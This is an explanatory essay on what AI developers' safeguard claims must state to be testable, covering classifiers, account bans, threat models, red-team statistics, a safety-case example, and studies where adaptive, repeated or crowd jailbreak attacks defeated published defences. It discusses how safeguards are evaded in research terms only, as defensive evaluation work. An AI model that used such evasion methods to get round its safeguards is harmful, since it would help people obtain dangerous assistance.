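# What a safeguard claim must specify to be checkable

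## What a safeguard claim is and how one is checked

In AI safety, a safeguard is a measure that stops people from getting harmful help from a deployed model. A safeguard claim is a developer's statement that its safeguards prevent some harmful use to some degree, such as that members of the public cannot use a chatbot to prepare a cyberattack or learn how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Developers make such claims because they now sell models that they consider dangerous without safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached a level of cyber capability that the company calls Critical, meaning that with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model two days later because it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently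 minimize the risk of severe harm".

People outside the company have to decide how far to believe a developer's safeguard claim. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, insurers, investors and policymakers live with the results but can scrutinise very little. An insurer has to price a policy, and a government has to decide whether a release calls for a response. The developer knows the safeguards best, but it also earns money from the release that the claim permits. Brundage and colleagues describe this as companies "grading their own homework" and note that the practice has a mixed record in other industries. Even a developer that sincerely believes its claim may have tested the wrong thing.

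### The layers of safeguard on a hosted model

Most safeguards exist only where the developer or a partner cloud company runs the model on its own servers and users send requests to it. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, sorts safeguards by purpose in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards keep users who have access from drawing out harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep dangerous users out, and maintenance safeguards keep the whole arrangement effective as attacks change. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose safeguards are fairly typical of real companies.

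In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline requests that might help with the harm in question. This layer can act only on what is in the conversation and anything the developer adds about the account, so a request that looks innocent on its own will usually get an answer. For Astra, OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that read the traffic to and from the model and sort it into harmful and harmless. In the set-up that Clymer and colleagues describe, an input classifier checks each request and rejects harmful ones before they reach the model. An output classifier then reads the request and answer together and can block the answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can run several classifiers at once, each covering one kind of harm. When one of them blocks a request to Claude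 Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable model and the user gets a notice, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Because classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests and sometimes block harmless ones, Anthropic deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". This margin complicates testing, because a prompt that gets past a classifier may have obtained only the probably harmless material in the margin.

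In offline monitoring, automated systems and human reviewers search logs of past traffic for patterns of misuse. They cannot take back an answer that a user already has, but they can find patterns that no check on a single message would reveal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how a user can combine individually permissible steps, spread over several sessions, accounts and products, into a harmful whole.

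Account bans act on the customer. OpenAI tells businesses that build on its older model GPT-5 that repeated high-risk requests will trigger an error and a warning email, and that it will cut off their access if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. A ban is about as effective as a new account is hard to open, so developers pair bans with identity checks. They can also use these checks to grant access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a verification programme through which organisations can apply to use the less restricted Mythos. But identity checks establish only what the developer has asked for. In June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time.

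### How people test safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds by what they unlock. Minor jailbreaks unlock only behaviour that is ambiguous or within the safety margin, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Developers do not agree on exactly where "universal" begins.

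Developers employ red teams to attack their safeguards and report what worked, so that they find jailbreaks before criminals do. AI models increasingly do this work too. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reports. Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that many software companies use for the same purpose. Developers publish some or all of the results in a system card, which is the main evidence most outsiders will see. It accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

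### One sentence, three readings

The claim "our safeguards make the model robust to jailbreaks" is invented, but it closely resembles real ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use".

The sentence can be true as a comparison, if it means that the new model refuses more of a fixed collection of jailbreak prompts than the old one did. On its own cyber collection, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. That is a real improvement, but a narrower one than the sentence suggests. According to the OpenAI system card, attacker models wrote the prompts for these tests with instructions to get past earlier GPT models, so older models were bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. To find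 out whether the gain carried over to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had kept out of Astra's training. It also tested the model alone, with the production classifiers switched off, so the results don't measure how the full set of safeguards performs.

Someone else might take the sentence to mean that no jailbreak works. That claim has the advantage that a single counterexample refutes it, but it is false, as developers acknowledge. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust and expects people to find jailbreaks of varying severity. By the end of June 2026, people had reported some for Fable 5, all of which the company considered minor.

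Most readers probably take the sentence to mean something in between, that the safeguards are good enough to keep dangerous people from getting dangerous help. This is the reading that matters, and no test could settle it. If a red team attacks the model for a month and finds nothing, a more skilled attacker might need only a day. If the team finds a prompt that works, the developer can reply that the answer was harmless, that real criminals lack the red team's skill, or that a ban would have ended the attempt in practice. Any of these replies might be correct, but the sentence settled none of these points in advance, so the developer would not have to accept any result as a refutation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered a disagreement of this type in the week of the model's launch, when a hacker announced a jailbreak and Anthropic answered that it was not a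 real one.

### What the sentence leaves out

Four pieces of information would have given the hacker and the company something definite to disagree about.

A checkable safeguard claim lists the covered pathways, meaning the routes from using the model to a specified harm that the developer claims to have blocked. Anthropic has published such a list for Fable 5's cyber classifiers. The classifiers should block work on ransomware, sabotage of power and water systems, and the development of exploits (working attacks on software flaws). They should allow fixing known flaws and analyzing captured malware, although the safety margin blocks some of that work too. The classifiers don't cover fraud without a cyber element or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, so getting Fable 5 to write a scam letter doesn't show that they failed.

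A safeguard claim must also specify the attacker profile, which covers the skill, time, money, knowledge and accounts of the people the safeguards are supposed to stop. Clymer and colleagues build their example around a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Evidence that safeguards stop this person is no evidence that they stop a state laboratory. The profile also affects what counts as a failure. OpenAI's lower threshold for biological risk concerns novices working with known pathogens. At that threshold, OpenAI is less concerned about a single bad answer getting through, because it hypothesises that a novice would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Testing the model's answers alone would not show whether this assumption about attackers holds.

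The access mode is the way a user reaches the model: a chat app, a programming interface, a fine-tuning service (which lets customers train the model further), a cloud reseller, a programme for vetted users, or a copy of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) on the user's own computer. Safeguards vary by access mode. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos by application, so any claim about "the model" has to be checked separately for each. When a user runs downloaded weights, the developer's classifiers, monitoring and bans don't apply, because nothing passes through the developer's servers.

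Last comes the evaluation protocol, the written procedure of the test: which requests, which testers, how much effort, how they score an answer, when they stop, and which version they attack. These details can reverse the impression that a result gives. In one of its tests OpenAI allows the attacker a budget of *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*. Imagine a model that refuses each attempt with probability 0.915, independently of the others. It refuses ten in a row with probability 0.915¹⁰, or about 0.41. The developer could truthfully report that the model refuses more than nine attacks in ten, and a critic could truthfully report that ten tries usually break it. (Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from each refusal, and some prompts fail however often one repeats them.)

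A protocol also has to state which safeguard layers were active during the test. Account bans are awkward to test alongside the other layers, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues propose leaving the accounts open, telling testers when they would have been banned, and adding a time penalty to their score. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by working out how long it takes to get around the identity checks.

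### Specific, checkable and true

A claim that supplies all four elements is specific, but it may still be false, and it may be impossible for anyone outside the company to check. Specificity, truth and checkability are easy to confuse, particularly when a document is long and full of numbers.

"Our safeguards make misuse harder" is too vague for an insurer to use, because it is true of almost any safeguards. An insurer could test the claim "No prompt gets past our safeguards", but it is false. A claim can also be specific and still be one that an outsider cannot check, as OpenAI's work on biology shows. OpenAI tests its safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with its own pathogen and threat actor. It keeps the details private because they could help an attacker, but it shared them with a few trusted third parties for feedback. The public account of Astra's safeguards is likewise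 a summary of a fuller internal report, which informed the decision to launch. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means that an ordinary reader cannot repeat the test and has to trust either OpenAI or the people OpenAI chose.

Some statements are specific about the outcome of a search rather than about the safeguard itself. In the system card for a later version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". This would be true even if such a jailbreak existed but nobody had told the company, so the strength of the evidence depends on who searched, for how long, and with what.

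Whether a claim is checkable also depends on who is checking. Anyone with an account can try a few prompts, but an ordinary user may not be able to tell which layer produced a refusal, and risks a ban by probing the monitoring. Better-equipped testers need the developer's cooperation, and even a government body may not get it. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK institute has no legal power to compel companies to share their models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

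Finally, a safeguard claim may be true only for a limited time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every finding to state its validity conditions, meaning the model version, configuration and period for which it holds. After Fable 5's launch, for example, Anthropic moved the boundary of its biology classifier so that it blocks many fewer harmless requests. Tests of the launch version therefore describe a boundary that is no longer in use. A claim can also become false without any change by the developer because, as the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains, new ways around safeguards emerge after release and more people try them.

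## The conceptual analysis of a testable claim

The covered pathways, attacker profile and access mode of a safeguard claim together come close to what computer security researchers call a threat model. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) describe a threat model as "a profile of attackers" that covers their motivation and capabilities. They pair it with a security goal, a requirement that protects something of value. One of their examples is a spam filter, which should block hostile messages (integrity) and let ordinary mail through (availability). A filter that blocks every message meets the integrity goal, so a claim about integrity alone can be true of a useless filter.

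*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper is mainly for researchers who defend image classifiers and similar systems against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system go wrong. Other researchers quickly broke most of the published defences, and Carlini and colleagues attribute much of this to poor evaluation. They argue that a defence without a threat model is often either impossible or trivial to falsify. The claim "our safeguards make the model robust to jailbreaks" is trivial to falsify if taken literally and impossible to falsify if taken loosely.

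The attacker's goal determines what counts as a failure. The maker of a malware scanner, for instance, may care only about malicious programs that the scanner passes as harmless, not harmless ones that it flags. The attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where they know everything about the model and its defences, to black-box, where they can at most send queries. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. AI safeguards do badly on that last condition because anyone with an account can see which requests a classifier blocks, and each refusal reveals a little about where its boundary lies.

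The attacker's capabilities need limits, because an attacker without constraints can typically get past any defence (*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, 2025). The limits should also be realistic. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) holds that anyone who studies a set of attacker rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. Requiring such an example makes it harder for a developer to choose an attacker for convenience. When in doubt, Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate the attacker.

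Stating a threat model benefits the developer by limiting which attacks count against its claim. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated model may be useful research but does not break the defence, since nobody claimed the defence would stop it.

### One sentence with seven slots

A full safeguard claim states that, for attackers A using access modes M along pathways P within budget B, the chance of meeting success criterion S on version V is at most e. Vendors provide a comparable statement under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying product security. The entries below are invented.

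| Slot | What the developer fills in | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| A | Attackers | Adults without training in biology, each working alone |
| M | Access modes | The chat app and the programming interface |
| P | Covered pathways | Growing any of ten listed pathogens |
| B | Budget | 100 hours of trying to evade the safeguards, and $30,000 |
| S | Success criterion | Useful answers to 20 of 40 test requests, under a written marking scheme |
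| V | Version | The model and its safeguards as of 1 March |
| e | Highest chance of success | 5% per attacker |

An outsider with enough money could try to refute this claim by recruiting people who fit A, giving them the budget, marking their answers and counting the successes. If the claim left out any one of the entries, the two sides could argue about the result indefinitely.

If the developer leaves A open, it can attribute every successful attack to the attacker's unusual skill. In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) model the defence of a computer network as a game in which defender and attacker take turns, and specify separately what must never happen and which moves the attacker may make. They prove that taking moves away from the attacker either enlarges the set of positions from which the defender can win or leaves it unchanged. By the same logic, a developer that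 rules out another kind of attacker after each failure never makes its claim harder to satisfy, and it can continue until the remaining attackers would pose little danger even without the safeguard.

If a claim leaves the access mode, M, unspecified, people can apply a result from one mode to all the others. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven defences, states that a precise threat model specifies whether attackers may send queries and what kind of output they receive. A test through the chat app is weak evidence about a fine-tuning service or about a programming interface, through which an attacker can send thousands of requests automatically.

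If P is left open, the developer can count only the harms it happened to test, while a critic can count any bad answer. A broad P is also hard to test. Clymer and colleagues note that the more routes to harm there are, the harder it is to write test requests that represent them. They suggest testing something that should be especially easy to obtain, such as help with simple malware that closely resembles ordinary programming. If users can't get even that, they probably can't get the rest, though this inference needs its own support from evidence or expert judgement.

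Putting a number on the attacker's budget, B, reconciles two of these sources that appear to disagree. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues that if one defence takes a second to break and an equally robust one takes ten seconds, robustness has not increased. Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by how long they delay an attacker. A ten-second delay is far below any serious attacker's budget, so it makes no difference, but a three-month delay might exceed what most novices would spend. If B is left unspecified, a developer can advertise any delay as protection.

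Whether a safeguard passes can depend on the success criterion. Hsain and Almuhammadi examined five versions of a simulated network and proved that in each one the defender had a strategy that always avoided the forbidden outcome. But against an attacker that learned as it went, two versions with nearly identical structure kept on average 22.7% and 80.7% of their machines clean. The two versions are therefore the same on whether such a strategy exists but very different on how many machines survive. Judging a chatbot by whether the model refused can likewise give a different result from judging it by whether the user learned anything useful.

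If a claim leaves the version V open, the developer can answer any successful attack by saying it has since fixed the problem, and a critic can cite a year-old failure against a model that has changed. Naming a version is hard when the system is updated often. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues retrains its assistant and its classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. A claim meant to hold for more than a day would have to specify this updating procedure and the model it started from.

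A claim that doesn't specify e uses words such as "low" or "robust" in place of a number. A number also needs a unit, because 5% could be the chance of success per request, per attacker, or across all attackers in a year. If 20 attackers each have an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability *p* of success, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when *p* is 1%. A true rate of 1% or more would therefore produce this result less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say that the result bounds the rate at 1% with 95% confidence. In general, *n* attempts without a success give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*. A single success among the 300 would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

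Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. To limit this attacker's overall chance of success to 5%, the developer needs a success rate of about 0.05% per attempt. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 5,800 test attempts without a success.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the 300 attempts consist of 30 ideas in ten wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has only 30 independent observations and the bound is close to 10%. If a developer reports only the total number of prompts, a reader can't tell how many of them were independent.

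A larger problem, which more attempts do not fix, is that the bound covers only attacks that come from the same source as the tested ones. Suppose one in 10,000 of the prompts a red team might write gets past the safeguards every time, and the rest never do. The average success rate is then 0.01%, and 300 prompts picked at random have only a 3% chance of including one that works. An attacker who has read the working prompt on a forum succeeds on the first try. The developer's low average is correct, but the claim was about the best attack that someone in A can find within B.

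Carlini and colleagues make the same distinction for image classifiers. A tester can estimate average performance by taking the mean over a few hundred or a few thousand sampled inputs, but this method does not work for the worst case. In their example, a system fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but a deliberate search may find one.

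Barreno and colleagues trace the difficulty to an assumption behind many machine learning methods, that the data a system receives later will resemble its training data. Attackers can break this assumption because they choose some of the data. Likewise, an attacker in a safeguard test who reads a refusal, guesses its cause and changes the next request is no longer sampling from a fixed collection. The attempts depend on the safeguard and on one another, so the formula (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ no longer applies.

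Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation fundamentally flawed if nobody has tried attacks designed for the defence being tested. Running existing attacks with their usual settings is not enough, since people tuned those attacks against older defences. By 2019, few defences designed to withstand adaptive attackers had done so. A developer should therefore say whether its testers knew how the safeguards worked and how long they had to adapt their attacks.

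One way to keep the statistics valid is to count whole campaigns instead of single attempts. Each tester who fits A gets the full budget and may adapt freely, and the whole campaign counts as one success or failure. To support the invented claim of at most 5% per attacker with 95% confidence, 59 testers would each have to spend 100 hours and all fail. Those 5,900 hours of work would be expensive but possible. The result still depends on whether the testers resemble the real attackers or are better than them. It also assumes that campaigns are independent, which is no longer true once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak and others copy it.

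### The UK institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (February 2025) offers developers a five-step procedure for building a claim and the case for it. A short template turns the steps into concrete questions for the developer to answer.

The developer begins by stating what its safeguards must achieve, which it can often do by rewriting its own rules. In the AI Security Institute's example, the rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model becomes the requirement that safeguards must prevent them from doing so. This makes a successful attack a failure of the safeguards rather than just a user's violation of the rules. The institute also calls it "valuable" to name the threat actors and any assumptions, but doing so is necessary, because without them the example requirement amounts to a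 promise that no jailbreak works for anyone.

In the second step, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. The institute leaves out protection against theft of the model, so a claim that follows its procedure assumes that nobody has stolen the weights. A careful developer would state this assumption. The institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and not every party needs to see all of them.

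The third step is to document evidence, which can include red-teaming of the whole arrangement or of single components, tests on existing collections of prompts, and automated attacks. The institute wants outsiders either to gather some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. A fixed collection of prompts cannot establish a claim about an attacker who adapts, but a red team with time to learn comes closer.

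Next the developer plans regular reassessments. Finally it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the requirement, and writes down the justification. The institute sees value in letting relevant third parties criticise this document and in publishing a version without the sensitive parts.

A developer could follow all five steps and still not know how good its safeguards need to be. The AI Security Institute later said the remaining challenge was deciding which metrics to use and what thresholds to set on them for a given level of risk. Some of its staff worked out one answer with Clymer and colleagues.

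### A safety case for a hypothetical developer

Their answer is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. It starts from a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each. The top claim, C0, is that the AI assistant does not raise the risk of some class of large-scale harm above a threshold T, an amount of expected harm such as deaths per year.

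Three claims support C0. C1 is that the assistant could add risk above T only by helping novices along one particular pathway. C2 is that the risk along this pathway stays below T as long as the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its procedures. C3 is that the safeguards will stay in place and keep working as long as the model is available. As before, a novice is an inexperienced person with less than $30,000.

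Most of the work goes into C2. Experts in the relevant harm write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. Red teamers then try to get the answers from the safeguarded model, in any order and wording, and graders mark each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The red teamers earn more if they succeed, and they own no shares in the developer. Each red teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards. The developer adds time for account bans, combines the curves and extends them into a smooth trend. A curve is more informative than a single success rate because readers can see how many requests are fulfilled after ten hours or a hundred.

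An uplift model then converts the curve into harm. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, *a*, the damage from each success, *D*, the distribution of the time that novices are willing to spend, *f*(*t*), and the chance of success after spending time *t*, *p*(*t*). Expected harm is

R = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

and the uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant at all. Safeguards enter the model as delay. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. With safeguards the same progress takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the evasion time from the red team's curve.

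Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten novices make an attempt each year, that the plan needs 60 requests at three a day, and that a novice who gets all 60 answers succeeds one time in ten. Without safeguards, the plan takes 20 days. If half of the novices last that long, the model predicts 0.5 successes a year. If the red team needed 40 days to evade the safeguards for all 60 requests, the plan takes 60 days instead. If only 5% of novices last that long, the prediction falls to 0.05 successes a year.

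That tenfold improvement depends heavily on the 5%, which would come from a survey of experts. If 25% of novices lasted 60 days, the model would predict 0.25 successes a year, even with the same red-team results. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its six assumptions are false, although a developer can choose each one so that it errs towards overstating the risk. For example, the model assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, and that novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not safeguards are in place.

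The red team keeps working while the model is in use, and the developer promises to act within one month if the estimated risk is heading above T. Clymer and colleagues say the month is arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards. In their example, a month is quick enough because the risk takes three months to cross T, as novices still need time to turn answers into harm. A month would be far too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days, and the paper leaves such cases open. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how often people try to cause harm, which is doubtful if the jailbreak makes the news.

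An outsider could check some parts of this argument much better than others.

| Part of the safety case | Evidence in the paper | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| No other pathway adds enough risk to matter (C1) | Expert assessment of capability tests | Refute it by finding another pathway; no test could fully confirm it |
| The developer responds within a month | Its written procedures | Inspect past responses or hold a drill |
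| The test requests represent what novices would ask | Expert assessment | Ask other experts for a new set and compare results |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the live ones | A comparison of the two; experts judge the one difference harmless | Compare the settings, with internal access |
| The red team is more capable than novices | Credentials, pay and resources | Repeat the test with another team |
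| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | An argument that other explanations are implausible | Look for differences, without being able to exclude them |
| Bans cost attackers as much time as claimed | A separate red team, plus expert judgement about illegal methods | Repeat the legal part |
| The uplift model does not understate risk | Expert assessment | Recalculate with other inputs, which are also judgements |
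| The safeguards stay in place (C3) | Commitments, and a judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove them | Retest the live model at intervals |

The parts an outsider can test mostly concern how hard the safeguards are to evade, though testing some of them requires internal records as well as queries to the model. Experts estimate how evasion time translates into harm, and an error in their estimate carries through to C0 however good the red team was. Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. That seems right, provided the developer publishes the measured curve next to the risk estimate. A reader who distrusts the experts' figures can then substitute others, or ignore the estimate and use the curve.

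### What a safeguard can observe and control

Better testing cannot remove some of a safeguard's limits, because they follow from its position between the user and the model. Alglave and Cousot (2026) derive these limits mathematically in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*. In their example, an AI agent helps a user called Oma renew her passport, and a safeguard accepts or rejects each step the agent proposes. They prove that if a run of events breaks the rules for the system's own actions, the first breach comes at a step the system controls, so the safeguard has a chance to stop it. The safeguard cannot control steps taken by the user or the outside world. If Oma edits the form after the agent has checked it, the safeguard cannot undo the edit, but it can refuse to rely on the old check.

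*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) recounts that researchers studying software monitors had already distinguished actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. The distinction also applies to AI safeguards. An output classifier can block an answer, while offline monitoring can only observe it. The developer can neither block nor observe what a user does at a laboratory bench.

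Alglave and Cousot also prove that a safeguard can accept every acceptable step and no others only if situations that look the same to it always require the same decision. If a nursing student and a poisoner send the same question about a drug from similar accounts, even a highly accurate classifier cannot accept the student's question and refuse the poisoner's. The most permissive rule that never makes a dangerous mistake accepts a step only when every situation that fits the observation is acceptable, so it refuses the student too. Anthropic's safety margin is a practical version of this trade-off. Identity checks and records of earlier sessions can improve the trade-off because they separate cases that look identical in a single message.

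The guarantee also depends on a list of possible situations that somebody has to supply. If the developer leaves out users who spread a task over several accounts, the safeguard may work exactly as designed and still accept steps it should have rejected. A safeguard claim can fail in the same way if an entry is missing from A or P.

These results affect where a developer should set the success criterion. Safeguards can influence whether a user obtains a particular answer, and a red team can measure this. But whether an attack takes place depends on events that the safeguards neither control nor observe. A developer that claims to prevent attacks therefore also needs an argument about what people do with the answers, such as the uplift model, and has to defend it separately from its red-team results.

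## Experiments that vary the attacker and the route

Researchers can test whether a safeguard's results depend on the attacker or the route by changing one and holding the rest of the test fixed. Few experiments fully isolate one factor, but those that come close find differences large enough to turn a near-perfect score into a near-total failure. A developer's claim therefore needs to specify both the attacker and the route.

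### Attackers who adapt

Carlini and colleagues complained in 2019 that researchers tested defences for image classifiers against attacks designed for something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in work on language models. They tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed collections of known attack prompts, or search programs not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, gave them plenty of computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

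Attacks on two of the defences succeeded 98% and 100% of the time on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The other ten defences mainly guard against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. That is a different threat from a user who wants harmful help, so the exact rates are weak evidence about safeguards against misuse, though the gap between the two ways of testing is still informative.

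Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, with no added defence and with each of seven defences. A fixed attack template succeeded 0% of the time in all eight set-ups. An automated search with up to 800 queries per scenario succeeded 75% of the time with no added defence and 47% of the time with the best one, so that defence helped but was far from perfect. Judged by the fixed template alone, all seven defences would have seemed perfect but also unnecessary, because the template failed without them too.

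In a comparison that varied only what the attacker knew, keeping the defence secret gave some protection, but not much. Against a defence called MELON on a model from Meta, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full information.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately left computing power unlimited because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much computation that takes. In some tests, the search also received a detector's confidence score, which ordinary customers may never see. A developer could fairly object on both grounds to using the results against a claim that assumes a small attack budget. But successful searches typically needed few queries, with medians from 13 to 110 across the various set-ups.

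### Attackers who try again

Even an attacker who learns nothing can repeat an attempt. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three automated attacks on two models, using 159 HarmBench requests and two graders. After 1,000 tries per request, the attacks had obtained answers to 72–100% of the requests, depending on the attack, model and grader.

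The number of tries also changed which attack looked more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth. By 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 93% of requests and the other on 75%. A developer that reports only single tries could therefore focus on the wrong attack.

Feng and colleagues explain the reversal by the way difficulty varies between requests. If every request had the same chance *p* of success per try, the share answered after *N* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In practice some requests give way almost at once and others resist for hundreds of tries. Feng and colleagues model the chances with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They then prove that when *N* is large, the share of requests still unanswered shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α). If S(*n*)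 is the share answered after *n* tries, this gives

S(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(*n*)) · (*n*/*N*)^α

For example, if an attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the formula predicts success on about 84% after 1,000 tries. Across their experiments, Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the result at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12 points, partly because it assumes that a request that failed 100 times will always fail.

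Researchers disagree about how far results can be extrapolated. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success does not follow a clean power law, and attributes an apparent change of pattern at large *N* to the limited size of the datasets. Feng and colleagues themselves warn that α is specific to one set of requests and one combination of attack, model and grader. A developer that makes a claim about 100,000 tries should label the figure as an extrapolation and publish the measured curve beside it.

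The average success rate of single tries can also rank two defences wrongly. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 tries at each of 100 requests against small open-weight models. On one model, a defence called SAGE stopped 99.8% of the 10,000 tries and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. About 20 tries got past SAGE and about 440 got past the classifier, but the 20 were spread over 12 requests and the 440 over only 10. An attacker who needs each answer only once gains nothing from repeated successes on the same request.

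Zhang and colleagues also show that the measured success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. On another model, 67 of 100 requests got past SAGE when any harmful answer counted, but only 24 did when the answer had to contain operationally useful specifics. They also report a mistake in an early run that would be easy to miss in someone else's test. Neither the prompt nor the model's settings varied between tries, so the hundred tries at a request amounted to one try copied a hundred times. They recommend counting the distinct responses, which a developer could report in a single line.

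### People and programs

Whether people or programs make better attackers depends largely on whether one counts people as a group or individually. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and compared the results with their automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. People did better by this measure, but it compares the combined results of many participants with a single run of a program. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

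*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. In records from Crucible, a set of AI hacking challenges, automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The paper counts each user separately, which removes the crowd's advantage. Users also chose their own methods, so the more skilled ones may have been more likely to automate.

The two findings are compatible because a program may beat most individuals and still lose to the best person in a large group. The attacker profile determines which figure matters. Checking a claim about lone novices requires the results of individuals, while checking one about people who share jailbreaks on a forum requires the result of the group.

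### The Constitutional Classifiers trials

Anthropic's trials of its Constitutional Classifiers used human attackers on a much larger scale than most academic studies. These classifiers learn from artificial examples that an AI generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding one jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

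An answer counted if an AI grader found that it had at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports had answers that counted for all ten questions, though nine had more than six. When an answer had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no report had more than five that counted. The most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the marking scheme, so some of their answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest.

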